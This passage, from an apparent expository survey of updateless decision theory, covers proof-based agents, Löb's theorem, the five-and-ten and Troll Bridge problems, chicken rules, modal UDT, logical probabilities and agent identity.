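where □ means "Peano arithmetic proves that". Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. So A is true if and only if arithmetic can prove that A implies O.

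If O is the same sentence as A, the implication is trivial to prove, so A and O are both true. Suppose instead that O is "not A", so the agent gets what it wants only if A is false. A proof that A implies "not A" would amount to a proof that A is false. But the existence of that proof would make A true, so arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. If arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists, so A is false and O is again true. The agent follows the same rule in both worlds but takes opposite actions, and neither world has a free variable.

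### Infinitely many worlds

A universal prior adds a difficulty, because the agent has to consider every world program at once. In a comment on that essay, Abram Demski observes that the agent needs no special interface to use a prior over all programs, and that it treats any program provably equivalent to its own as a copy of itself. He proposes that the agent spend a limited time searching for proofs that an output leads to at least a certain expected utility, then return the output with the highest proven minimum.

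An agent can compare the minimum values of its actions when it can't compute the exact ones. In one of cousin_it's puzzles, one action yields 5 and another yields 10, and the agent gets 1 more in either case if Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction. No program can be sure of computing the total, since the search for a contradiction may never end. But as Nesov notes, the agent can prove that the first action yields 5 or 6 and the second 10 or 11, which is enough to choose the second.

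With a universal prior, the proven minimums may be much too rough. A physical world that takes 2,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^−2000. A 100-bit program whose payoff the agent can't work out weighs 2^1900 times as much. The agent might prove a slightly higher minimum for that program under output 1 than under output 2 only because of the order in which it found the proofs. That difference would outweigh everything that happens in the physical world. The agent could leave the short program out of both totals, but then it would be assuming, without proof, that the program doesn't depend on its output.

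Worlds can also depend on A in opposite ways. World 1 writes A's output, and a program that swaps outputs 1 and 2 before writing is only a few bits longer. If the swapped version is 5 bits longer, it has 1/32 of World 1's weight, and the agent should act as if World 1 were real. On another universal machine, the swapped version could be the shorter one. A can't use percepts to tell the two apart if it has to act before it sees what the world writes.

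The agent also needs a payoff for every program, including those with unfamiliar physics. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011) concedes that it seems hard to detect humans, or even paperclips, in the history of an arbitrary physics program. It suggests giving the agent a string of bits that describes the shape of a paperclip and asking it to make that string more probable under the universal prior. The prior is a fixed mathematical object, but its definition refers to all programs, including worlds that contain the agent, so the agent may be able to prove that the string's probability depends on its output. (The essay calls the idea scary, because well-meaning people might try it with a description of human happiness.)

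Three readers disagreed about how long a program must be to extract a string from a universe that contains it. One objected that the particles in computer memory look nothing like the string stored there, and another answered that a short program can translate between them. The third doubted this, and thought that finding and reading the memory might often take more data than describing the universe and the string together. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* explicitly includes program length in its utility functions, which count every possible decoding of a universe into familiar concepts and weight each one by the length of the shortest program for it. An agent with such a utility function still needs a way to locate whatever it cares about, even though it doesn't need to locate itself.

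## False counterfactuals and the attempts to exclude them

A proof search can tell World 1 from World 3 only until someone works out what A returns. Once there is a proof that the prime-counting A returns 1, the statement "if A returns 2, the payoff is u" is provable in both worlds for every number u, because its premise is false.

In logic, a refuted premise implies every statement, but people seem able to reason about impossible cases without this collapse. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. If P equalled NP, we could quickly solve every problem whose solutions we can quickly check, and the internet's encryption would fail. This would still sound right after someone proved that P and NP differ.

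Such implications can lead to a wrong judgement about dependence or to a bad decision, and either can happen without the other. Someone who proves "if A returns 2, the payoff is 20" about World 3 would be wrong to conclude that the payoff depends on A. That mistake does no harm to A, which just counts primes. But an agent that chooses its output by such implications can make a bad decision even though every implication it uses is valid.

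### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it only wants money. *Embedded Agency* writes this as two programs. The world returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form

"if A returns 5, the world returns x, and if A returns 10, the world returns y",

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

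If the agent searches for proofs long enough, it always takes the five, even though the true payoffs are 5 and 10. This happens because Löb's theorem makes the following statement S provable: "if A returns 5, the world returns 5, and if A returns 10, the world returns 0".

As with the two programs that cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, it is enough to prove that S would be true if a proof of it existed. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists what the theorem requires besides sentences that refer to themselves:

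- If the theory proves something, it also proves that it is provable.
- If an implication and its premise are provable, so is the conclusion, and the theory can prove this.
- The theory can prove that whatever is provable is provably provable.

*Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (2025) notes that the usual definition of provability meets conditions of this kind. These conditions also imply that a consistent theory of this sort can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

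The proof of Löb's theorem is short:

1. Construct a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".
2. Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable, and so is "L is provable". Together they give a proof of S.
3. The theory can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then S is provable".
4. By assumption, it also proves "if S is provable, then S". It therefore proves "if L is provable, then S", which is equivalent to L.
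5. Now L is provable, the theory can prove that it is, and S follows.

To apply this to the two bills, we have to show that S would be true if the agent could find a proof of it:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S within the agent's reach. The proof gives x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5.
2. The world then returns 5, which makes the first half of S true.
3. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of S has a false premise and is true as well.

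These steps only require reading the two programs, so the theory can carry them out. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the five.

The statement the theory proved, "If A returns 10, the world returns 0", is true because the agent doesn't take the ten. *Embedded Agency* points out that the mistake is stable, so more thinking doesn't correct it. Experience doesn't either, because the agent never takes the ten and never sees what it would have received.

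### Accepting a proof too early

The agent in this example is biased, since it takes the ten only if it finds no reason to take the five. *Embedded Agency* also considers an agent that accepts any proof about the payoffs of both actions and takes the better one. Its choice depends on the order of its search. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the true payoffs follow from a few lines of code. But we could replace the world with an equivalent program that is much harder to work through. The proof of the true payoffs then gets longer, while the spurious proof stays about the same length because it bypasses the complicated part.

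Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) builds an example around this. The agent is given a finished proof as input. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem itself. The agent receives 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action.

The proof comes from a program Q, which searches through all proofs until it finds one of the statement X, "action 1 leads to 5, and any other action leads to at most 5". If X is provable, Q finds a proof and gives it to the agent, which checks it, finds no error and takes action 1. The first half of X is then true because action 1 leads to 5, and the second half is true because the agent took no other action. So if X is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

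Q is deliberately designed to search only for X, but Slepnev shows how a designer could build something similar by accident. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before it pays the 10. A genuine proof that action 2 is best must work through this calculation, but the spurious proof for action 1 need not. A search that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the right action, but through a wrong judgement about dependence.

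Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out how much an agent must know about its own search for this to happen. The theory must establish that a proof of "taking the ten leads to 0" would exist and that the agent would find it before any proof that the ten leads to something else. If the argument worked without knowledge of the search order, a parallel argument would show that the agent takes the ten, and the theory would contradict itself.

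He then studies an agent that checks the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and keeps the first one that provably follows from the action. Its choice depends only on two numbers for each action, the true payoff and the first payoff it checks. If the agent chooses between a five and a ten, the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and ties go to the ten, his theorem implies that the agent takes the five exactly when it checks 0 first for the ten and 5 or 10 first for the five.

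### Limiting or comparing proof lengths

Slepnev's original agent avoided some of these problems by collecting every proof up to a maximum length before acting. When choosing between two bills, it would record the genuine result that taking the ten leads to a payoff of 10, and a lower spurious payoff for the same action would do no harm. The length limit protects the agent as long as the genuine proofs fit within it and proofs about the agent's own output don't.

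The limit on proof length is hard to choose. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev calls it a "magic constant" that we can't derive from the world program. If a world does a long calculation before returning a utility, the genuine proof may be longer than the spurious one, in which case any limit that allows the genuine proof also allows the spurious one.

A reader of that post suggested comparing proof lengths instead. An implication would count as spurious if its shortest proof works by refuting the premise or proving the conclusion outright. Slepnev replied that someone could change the formal system to make some proofs longer, and so make this criterion fail through an argument based on Löb's theorem.

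*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a problem that needs no tampering with the formal system. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if arithmetic proves that this leads to 10, and action 2 otherwise. Practically every mathematician believes that arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 should pay 10. Yet arithmetic proves that it pays 0:

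1. If the agent takes action 1, then arithmetic proves that action 1 leads to 10.
2. Arithmetic then also proves that the agent takes action 1, because it can verify the proof that the agent relied on. It therefore proves that the payoff is 10.
3. The payoff is 10 only if arithmetic is consistent, so arithmetic proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, arithmetic is then inconsistent, and action 1 pays 0.

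This proof is short and doesn't refute its own premise. Arithmetic can't prove that the agent avoids action 1, since that would again amount to proving its own consistency. So comparing the implication with a refutation of its premise gives no reason to reject it, even though the consistency of arithmetic doesn't depend on which action a program takes.

### Taking any action one provably won't take

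A different repair changes the agent so that, before it looks at payoffs, it checks whether the theory proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. Vladimir Nesov worked out this "chicken rule", also called playing chicken with the universe, in 2011.

Slepnev's 2011 agent combines the rule with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always knows whether a program will stop. The agent can use it to learn whether a statement has a proof of any length, since a program that searches for the proof stops only if there is one. It then follows three steps:

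1. If the theory proves that A doesn't return a, for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that the theory proves "if A returns a, the world returns u". Give up if some action has no such payoff.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

If the theory proves only truths, the chicken rule never takes effect, because it would make the agent take an action the theory had proved it wouldn't take. So there is no action that the theory proves the agent won't take. Each action therefore has only one provable payoff. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the world's code shows that taking one box leads to 1,000,000. If the theory also proved that taking one box leads to 42, it would prove that the agent doesn't take one box, and the chicken rule would then make the agent take one box.

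With this rule, Slepnev can define what it means for a decision to be optimal in a world where only one decision is possible. An action is optimal relative to a theory if the theory proves that it leads to the highest payoff. The agent always takes such an action if there is one. The definition needs no limit on proof length, but no computer can run the agent. The definition also identifies no optimal action when some action lacks a provable payoff, as often happens in games between players with different payoffs.

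Benson-Tilsen's result provides some evidence that we can't do without the rule. He proves that, for his class of agents, the only search strategy that guarantees the best payoff in every world is to check the highest conceivable payoff first for every action. This strategy amounts to playing chicken, because if the theory proved that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent would find a "proof" that this action leads to the highest payoff and would have a reason to take it. He still finds the rule unattractive because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

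In the comments on Slepnev's post, one reader first hoped that the rule would solve the problem of counterfactuals in general, but later doubted it because we could get the same consistent hypotheticals by replacing every occurrence of the agent in the world with an equivalent program that the theory can't analyse. If we could find all those occurrences, we would already have solved the problem.

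### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is a version of this agent in provability logic, the logic of sentences with □. It goes through the payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it checks the actions in order and returns the first one that provably leads to that payoff. If no action provably leads to any payoff, it returns a default action.

This search order makes a separate chicken rule unnecessary. With the two bills, the agent first checks whether taking the five provably leads to 10. Arithmetic could prove this only if it also proved that the agent doesn't take the five. But the agent would then take the five, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic is sound, no such proof exists. The agent next checks whether taking the ten provably leads to 10. This follows from the world's code, so the agent takes the ten.

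In general, this search also needs an oracle, but some problems become computable when every program involved is a sentence of provability logic. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses an algorithm that determines what such agents do against each other, without searching through proofs one by one.

Benja Fallenstein proved an optimality result for modal UDT on problems in which the payoff provably depends only on which action the agent takes. For each such problem, adding some true axiom to arithmetic lets modal UDT get the best payoff any agent could get. A later post, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, compares modal UDT with any rival decision theory. Suppose the rival takes action i and gets payoff j, and modal UDT's axioms are strong enough to prove this. Then they also prove that action i leads to j. Since modal UDT checks the best payoffs first, it either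 reaches this pair or has already stopped at a payoff at least as good. A note under the post reports that a strong enough axiom about consistency can replace the special axiom for each problem.

Which axiom is strong enough depends on the problem, and no axiom works for every problem. For example, a world could contain a copy of one version of modal UDT and give a reward of 10 to an agent that acts differently from the copy and nothing to one that acts the same. That version gets nothing, while a program that always takes the action the copy doesn't take gets 10. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* reports a similar result for a variant called escalating modal UDT, which does worse on one problem than an agent that always takes the same action.

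The world with the copy also shows that "optimal" can mean either that no other program would do better in the agent's place or that no other output from the agent would do better. Some programs do better than modal UDT when we put them in its place. But modal UDT made no mistake in its choice of output, because the copy would have matched any other output too. Fallenstein's results use the first meaning. They apply to a problem with a place where we can insert different agents, and *Embedded Agency* remarks that dividing the world into an agent and a hole for the agent is most of the work.

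### Judging an agent from outside

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, want a procedure that takes a description of an environment and of any agent in it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. This is a stricter standard than producing an agent that does well, and searching for proofs fails to meet it in very simple cases.

One false counterfactual appears in the shorter version of the paper, where an agent can choose High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but always chooses Low. If we ask proof-based UDT which action would have been best, it starts with the highest payoff, 3, and may check Med before High. The agent provably never chooses Med, so the procedure can prove "if the agent chooses Med, the payoff is 3" and returns Med instead of the correct answer, High.

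Soares and Fallenstein note that the procedure avoids this error when it evaluates itself, for the same reason that modal UDT avoids it in the case of the two bills, but they find it troubling that the procedure can't evaluate other programs. This objection seems decisive if we want to know what depends on a given A. The A that counts primes has no chicken rule, and its output is provable. If we run the search for this A in World 3, the search gives 20 as the result of returning 2, although nothing in World 3 depends on A. To prevent this, we'd have to replace A with a program whose output the theory can't prove, and then we'd be asking about a different program.

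So the chicken rule can prevent bad decisions by agents that follow it, but it doesn't correct the underlying test of dependence.

### Troll Bridge

The rule doesn't always prevent bad decisions either. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* retells the consistency example as a story and credits its results to Sam Eisenstat. A troll guards a bridge that an agent wants to cross, and blows it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the simplest version means that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion −10, and staying away 0. The agent takes the action with the highest provable payoff.

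Arithmetic can prove that crossing leads to an explosion:

1. Suppose that "crossing leads to −10" is provable, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Staying away provably leads to 0, so the agent must also have found a proof that crossing leads to something better than −10.
3. Arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for crossing. It also proves that the agent crosses, so it is inconsistent.
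4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff really is −10.
5. So if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent decides not to cross the bridge. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would cause an explosion, and to its reasoning as if it could control whether arithmetic is consistent. He doesn't object to the decision itself, since an agent that relies on proof can't establish that the bridge is safe. The decision is defensible even though the agent is wrong about what depends on its action.

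The agent also decides wrongly in a second version, where it uses probabilities and assigns zero to anything that logic refutes. If it gives an action probability zero, it takes that action, which is a chicken rule for probabilities. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing would be bad. Even if the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, the agent would give up the gain of 10 from crossing, because it never weighs that gain against the small risk that its logic is unsound.

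One reader defended the agent's decision not to cross. The reader argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means it has proved its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out what a move leads to before calling it insane. Otherwise she might avoid a move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because she avoids it. Demski's position is more convincing as an account of dependence, because the agent's reasoning shows what we could infer from seeing it cross, not what the consequences of crossing would be.

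Demski calls the result a catch-22. Agents need the chicken rule to exclude the common kind of spurious proof, but all his examples of Troll Bridge depend on some version of it. The theory can't prove its own soundness, so it can't rule out that the chicken rule takes effect. It may imply that an action the agent doesn't take could happen only if the rule took effect, which is exactly the case the troll punishes.

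### Randomness and ignorance

We might try to avoid these problems by making the agent take every action with some small probability. No action is then impossible, and the agent can learn from experience what each one leads to. But *Embedded Agency* describes a case where this experience would mislead the agent. Someone who can read the agent's code interviews it for a job as a security guard. A rare random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but an agent that steals as a matter of policy wouldn't get the job. An agent that learns from its random thefts could therefore wrongly conclude that it would also get away with stealing deliberately.

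Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar problem with accidents. If an agent would take the best action only after a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, then taking that action is evidence of damage. An agent that reasons from this evidence would expect to pay a large sum to have itself reset if it took the best action, so it might judge that action to be bad.

Copies cause another difficulty. Slepnev pointed out in the comments on his 2011 post that a randomised version of his agent works as intended only if all the copies use correlated random numbers. Someone would have to know where the copies are to arrange that within a world program.

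Demski's examples include learning agents that explore at random while also respecting proofs. If the troll punishes random crossings, such an agent may cross successfully for a long time, then find the proof based on Löb's theorem and stop. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski discusses two easier solutions to the bridge problem. The agent could give less than full weight to what it has proved, or it could use a separate notion of its actions' consequences, such as physical or logical causation. Demski wanted a harder solution, in which the agent makes the right decision while assigning probability 1 to everything it has proved. For an agent trying to find itself in a world program, the separate notion of consequences would have to be the test of dependence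 that the proofs were supposed to supply.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves, and proposes two weaker systems in which the argument for Löb's theorem fails. These systems could block proofs that make themselves true. But the false implications about the A that counts primes need only a proof that A returns 1 and the rule that a false premise implies anything, so they don't rely on Löb's theorem.

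More recent work on updateless agents mostly doesn't use proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define an agent that chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility given the statement "I do *a*". They ask when such an agent would want to keep its way of making decisions, and cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Troll Bridge shows that using probabilities isn't enough to remove the difficulty, because an agent that accepts every proof it finds can still find the harmful proof.

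Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches. Their basic theorems assume that a decision problem is fair, meaning that the agent's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. They explain that the statement "I do a" is neither a contradiction nor a tautology for the agent if it doesn't already know its own policy. An agent with its source code and unlimited time to reason would know its policy. The definition therefore needs an agent that hasn't finished working out what it will do and that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has neither proved nor refuted.

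## Replacing proof with logical probability

Anyone can prove that the prime-counting A returns 1, but someone who hasn't counted yet can reasonably give each output a probability of 1/2. This person can also estimate the expected payoff if A returns 2. It should be close to 20 in World 2, which does the same counting in rewritten code, and 10 in World 3, which only stores a 1. An outcome then depends on A to the extent that its expected value changes with the output we assume for A.

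Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about logical facts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a reasoner must be at least as sure of a conclusion as of any statement that implies it. A perfect reasoner would therefore already be certain of the digit. A test of dependence needs probabilities for a reasoner who hasn't yet noticed all the implications.

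### Coin flips without short contradictions

Vanessa Kosoy gives one definition of such probabilities in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, and credits Benja Fallenstein with proposing it first. It uses a formal system F, such as Peano arithmetic, and a number D, the "depth of analysis", which limits how much reasoning we do:

1. Toss a fair coin for every statement in F to decide whether it counts as true or false.
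2. If the results contain a contradiction of length D or less, toss all the coins again.
3. The probability P_D(s) is the chance that statement s counts as true once the results pass.

For example, take three statements: Y, "Y implies X", and X. If we flip a coin to decide whether each one is true, there are eight equally likely results. Suppose D is only large enough for us to notice that the first two statements can't be true while X is false. Seven results remain, and X is true in four of them, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 4/7. At a greater depth, we would also reject the results where "Y implies X" is false even though Y is false or X is true. That leaves four results, and X is true in two of them, so its probability returns to 1/2.

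A statement with a short enough proof gets probability 1, and one with a short enough refutation gets 0. Statements longer than D stay at 1/2.

To calculate an expected payoff, Kosoy writes the payoff U as a binary number between 0 and 1:

E_D(U) = Σ 2^−k · P_D("the k-th digit of U is 1").

Adding up the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities wouldn't work. For every number v that takes more than D symbols to write, the statement "U equals v" has probability 1/2, so the sum would be infinite.

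The value of an output c is then E_D(U | "A returns c"), which uses only the results where "A returns c" counts as true. This is defined only if the statement has positive probability, so Kosoy picks the largest D at which it does. If A does return c, there is no largest D, and the value is the limit as D grows.

### Two outputs at three depths

We can try this on the payoffs of 10 and 20, divided by 40 to fit between 0 and 1. This gives 1/4 and 1/2, which are 0.01 and 0.10 in binary. Suppose contradictions of length 500 are enough to work out the payoff from the output, while refuting "A returns 2" takes one of length 5,000.

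| Depth D | World 1 if A returns 1 | World 1 if A returns 2 | World 3 if A returns 1 | World 3 if A returns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4,999 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5,000 | 1/4 | Undefined | 1/4 | Undefined |

At depth 100, the digits of the payoff are still coin flips, so every expected payoff is 1/2. At depth 4,999, the link between output and payoff fixes all the digits that matter. At depth 5,000, no results are left in which A returns 2. The test therefore uses depth 4,999 for output 2, and shows that the payoff depends on A in World 1 but not in World 3. The test works even if A doesn't follow a chicken rule or any other decision theory, so we can apply it to a program from outside, which we couldn't do with the proof search.

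The example relies on a gap between 500 and 5,000 that may not exist. Kosoy notes that D doesn't limit the total length of a proof, because all statements have truth values at once and a contradiction only has to contain the "thickest" step. A count of the primes is long, but its lines are short, such as "there are 24 primes below 97, and 97 is prime". Each line implies the next, so a small D is enough to determine the total.

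When the test relied on a proof search, we could keep A's output unknown by making A count the primes below 10^30. With logical probability, that count only adds some digits to each line. If showing that World 2's code agrees with A takes a longer statement, the test refutes "A returns 2" before it finds the link, and misses the dependence. The construction seems safer for programs that need a lot of memory.

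### Stopping just before the answer

One reader of Kosoy's essay asked whether it is a good idea to stop the analysis just before the system proves what the agent does. The reader thought this would avoid the five-and-ten problem but suspected it might cause other problems. Kosoy replied that stopping there gives the right values in simple cases, where a short proof leads from each output to its payoff.

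In more complex cases, the worry seems justified, because the outputs get different amounts of analysis. Suppose output 2 leads to a payoff of 0, but it takes a depth of 10,000 to find this out. The analysis stops at 4,999, where the digits may still be coin flips, and output 2 gets a value of about 1/2. The analysis of output 1 never stops, since A does return 1, so output 1 gets its true value of 1/4 and looks worse than output 2 only because we know less about output 2.

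Readers also argued about whether the probabilities settle as D grows. They do for statements that F can prove or refute. For an undecidable statement X, one reader expected the probability to keep changing, because there is always some new statement Y that hasn't yet appeared in any contradiction. However far the process has gone, rejecting the results where Y and "Y implies X" are true and X is false then raises the probability of X from 1/2 to about 0.57 again.

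Kosoy answered that this argument would also apply to a symbol X that no axiom mentions. Every consistent set of results has a mirror image in which X has the opposite truth value, so the probability of X should stay at about 1/2 at every depth. The reader still suspected that the probabilities don't converge, but admitted that the argument needed more work. Kosoy's reply looks right for X, since a larger D removes the contradictions that favour X and those that favour its opposite almost together. Neither had a proof for undecidable statements in general.

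Another reader described a similar procedure that does converge. It goes through the statements from short to long, tosses a coin to label each one true or false, and searches for contradictions in proofs no longer than the current statement. When it finds one, it reverses the label of the last statement involved. For any n, the labels of the first n statements eventually stop changing. But Kosoy only needs convergence for the digits of the payoff, which F can settle if the utility function is computable.

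### Scoring a program under a universal prior

Kosoy uses these values to measure how intelligent a program is when it runs on a physical machine. The measure uses the innate model N that says where the machine is, the decoder Q that reads its program, and the same weights as before,

2^−L(H) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)),

for a hypothesis H of length L(H) that stays compatible with N for t(H) steps. Let t, the time that N should hold, be 1,000 steps. A 20-bit hypothesis that contradicts N after 10 steps keeps only 1 percent of its usual weight, which leaves about 9.5 × 10^−9. A 25-bit hypothesis that agrees with N for 5,000 steps keeps 99 percent and ends up at about 3.0 × 10^−8, three times as much.

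The score of a program q is the weighted average, over all hypotheses, of

E_max(U(Y(H)) | "Q(Y(H)) = q"),

where Y(H) is the history that H produces and "max" stands for the largest usable depth. H already determines which program is in the machine's memory, and the condition asks what to expect if that program were q. A simpler formula would keep only the hypotheses where the machine really contains q. But then q could get a high score for turning up in pleasant universes, even if it did nothing to make them pleasant.

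N and Q stipulate one location for the agent, but other copies and predictors still count, because the utility function covers the whole history and their behavior may be linked to the statement that the machine contains q. The score also includes the side effects of running q. In Soares's game, where a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent runs too hot, a program that computes less could score higher. A test based only on outputs would miss this difference.

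A reader objected that the history "1, 2, 3, 4 …" takes very few bits and could outweigh the true hypothesis even if it contradicts N after one step. Kosoy replied that a large enough t suppresses such hypotheses, but the formula doesn't quite support this. If one hypothesis stays compatible with N a thousand times as long as another, the second factor gives it an advantage of at most 1,000 times, or about 10 bits, but the true hypothesis may be thousands of bits longer than "1, 2, 3, 4 …". A better defence might be that no program can achieve anything in that history, so it should add about the same amount to every program's score.

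The same reader worried about hypotheses in a different format. If N describes classical particles, a quantum-mechanical hypothesis seems to contradict it at once. Kosoy answered that H must include a translation into N's terms, and that the translation's length counts. Here, the translation would explain how quantum mechanics produces classical objects on a large scale.

### An ideal machine and a physical one

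In March 2014, Kosoy replaced this measure because an agent that noticed even a small early violation of N would lose all reason to trust its own mind. For example, if N described the agent as a brain made of elementary particles, the agent couldn't cope with learning that it was in fact a simulation that modeled nothing smaller than molecules.

The new version uses two universes. In the ideal one, the machine always works as N describes. The physical one comes from the ordinary universal prior and may contain damaged machines, several machines or none. The decoder reads q from the ideal universe, while the utility function depends only on the physical one. Only logical probability connects the two, so this version no longer stipulates where the agent is in the physical world. The disadvantage is that the utility function now has to make sense for every possible history.

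Kosoy also changed the logical probabilities. To estimate a digit of the payoff, we pick random strings of bits until one encodes a proof that "the program is q" implies a 0 or a 1 there, and use that digit. Shorter proofs are more likely to come up. If the genuine proof takes 100 bits and a spurious one for the other digit takes 150, the wrong digit has a probability of about 2^−50. This method doesn't need a cutoff before the answer becomes known, but the genuine proof must be shorter than the spurious one. Comparing proof lengths already failed for the agent whose payoff depends on the consistency of arithmetic, and that case seems to be a problem here too.

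A third version deals with the choice of universal machine. Suppose the prior gives a high weight to a universe inhabited by "Snarks", which reward any robot whose code is "000000…" and eat all others. That useless code would then get the highest score. To fix this, Kosoy gives the agent a childhood. A child machine receives the inputs but has no outputs, and it only writes a program for an adult machine. The human operators choose when this program is copied into the adult.

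The score of a child program q assumes that the adult receives whatever q would have written, given the inputs. It doesn't assume that q is physically in the child machine, so the Snarks can't reward the child's code. The child reasons like AIXI, as if it were outside the world and connected to it by a channel, but the adult program it writes is part of the physical world. Kosoy had no theorem showing that this construction makes the choice of universal machine unimportant, and expected the same bias to reappear in the logical probabilities.

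### Identity by code or by origin

An updateless agent usually refers to itself by quining, which means obtaining its own source code. It then treats everything linked to the output of that code as under its control. *Identity and quining in UDT* argues that source code is too little information to identify an agent, because the person who builds a robot knows where it is and has no reason to make it identify with other programs that happen to have the same code.

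The essay's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates a UDT agent in the player's place instead of the player, and fills the second box only if that agent would leave the first one. A UDT agent sees no difference from the ordinary problem, so it takes one box and gets 1,000,000, while an agent that takes both gets 1,001,000. A UDT agent that knew about the problem in advance would therefore want to change its own decision theory.

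The proposed alternative starts from the agent's precursor, which is the programmer or earlier program that produces it. The agent asks what utility to expect if its precursor produced one program or another. Assuming that the precursor produced a particular program gives no information about what the predictor's UDT agent does, so the new agent takes both boxes. In the essay, XDT is the name for the correct theory of this kind, whatever its details turn out to be.

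| Whom the predictor simulates | Player | Boxes taken | Player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A UDT agent | UDT | Second only | 1,000,000 |
| A UDT agent | XDT | Both | 1,001,000 |
| An XDT agent | XDT | Both | 1,000 |
| An XDT agent | UDT | Both | 1,000 |

One reader found the third row absurd, because an XDT agent could get 1,000,000 by taking only the second box. The essay's author replied that the precursor can't change what XDT does. If XDT takes both boxes, the second box is empty, and no other program would get more than 1,000. The results on modal UDT have the same ambiguity. XDT does as well as any program we could put in its place, but a different output from XDT would have led to a higher payoff.

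An agent with enough computing power might suspect that its precursor produced an XDT agent. Its choice would then be linked to the predictor's simulation again, and it might take only one box. The essay first tries to avoid this problem by supposing that the precursor produces a table of answers instead of a reasoning program. Such a table would be astronomically large for long inputs, so a later version considers programs with a time limit.

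Under this approach, a copy of A matters if it has some connection to A's origin. Copies still cooperate if somebody copied the agent or its precursor, but they need not if the same code turned up by coincidence. World 4 runs every program, including A, without anyone having copied it, so an agent that identifies itself by origin could apparently ignore that run. An agent that identifies itself by source code would have to include it.

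Wei Dai raised a related case in the comments on *Identity and quining in UDT*. An AI built by humans meets an AI built by aliens, and each can arm itself or not. If both are UDT agents, each may decide not to arm because it expects the other to decide the same way. But human programmers aren't UDT agents, and might do better to build an AI that arms. According to Dai, if both AIs use the new theory, the choice depends on how closely the human designer's decision is linked to the alien designer's.

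Dai also objected that a powerful agent could simulate its precursor and learn which program the precursor produced. All the other possibilities would then be false conditions, as in the proof search. The author suggested calculating the expected utility with only as much computing power as the precursor had. This also stops the analysis early, so it may have the same weakness as Kosoy's cutoff.

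### Prices for mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductors assign probabilities to all statements in a formal language and refine them day by day, while a slow process lists theorems. Each probability is the price of a share that is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The prices form a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

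One of this condition's many consequences is that the price of a statement that can't be refuted can't approach zero. If it did, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. The trader would never spend more than a dollar in total, but could collect as many shares as it liked, each of them possibly worth a dollar. The condition forbids this.

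Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes such prices. Unlike Kosoy's probabilities, the prices provably converge, even for undecidable statements. But the algorithm is extremely slow, and no program can calculate how long we have to wait for a reliable price.

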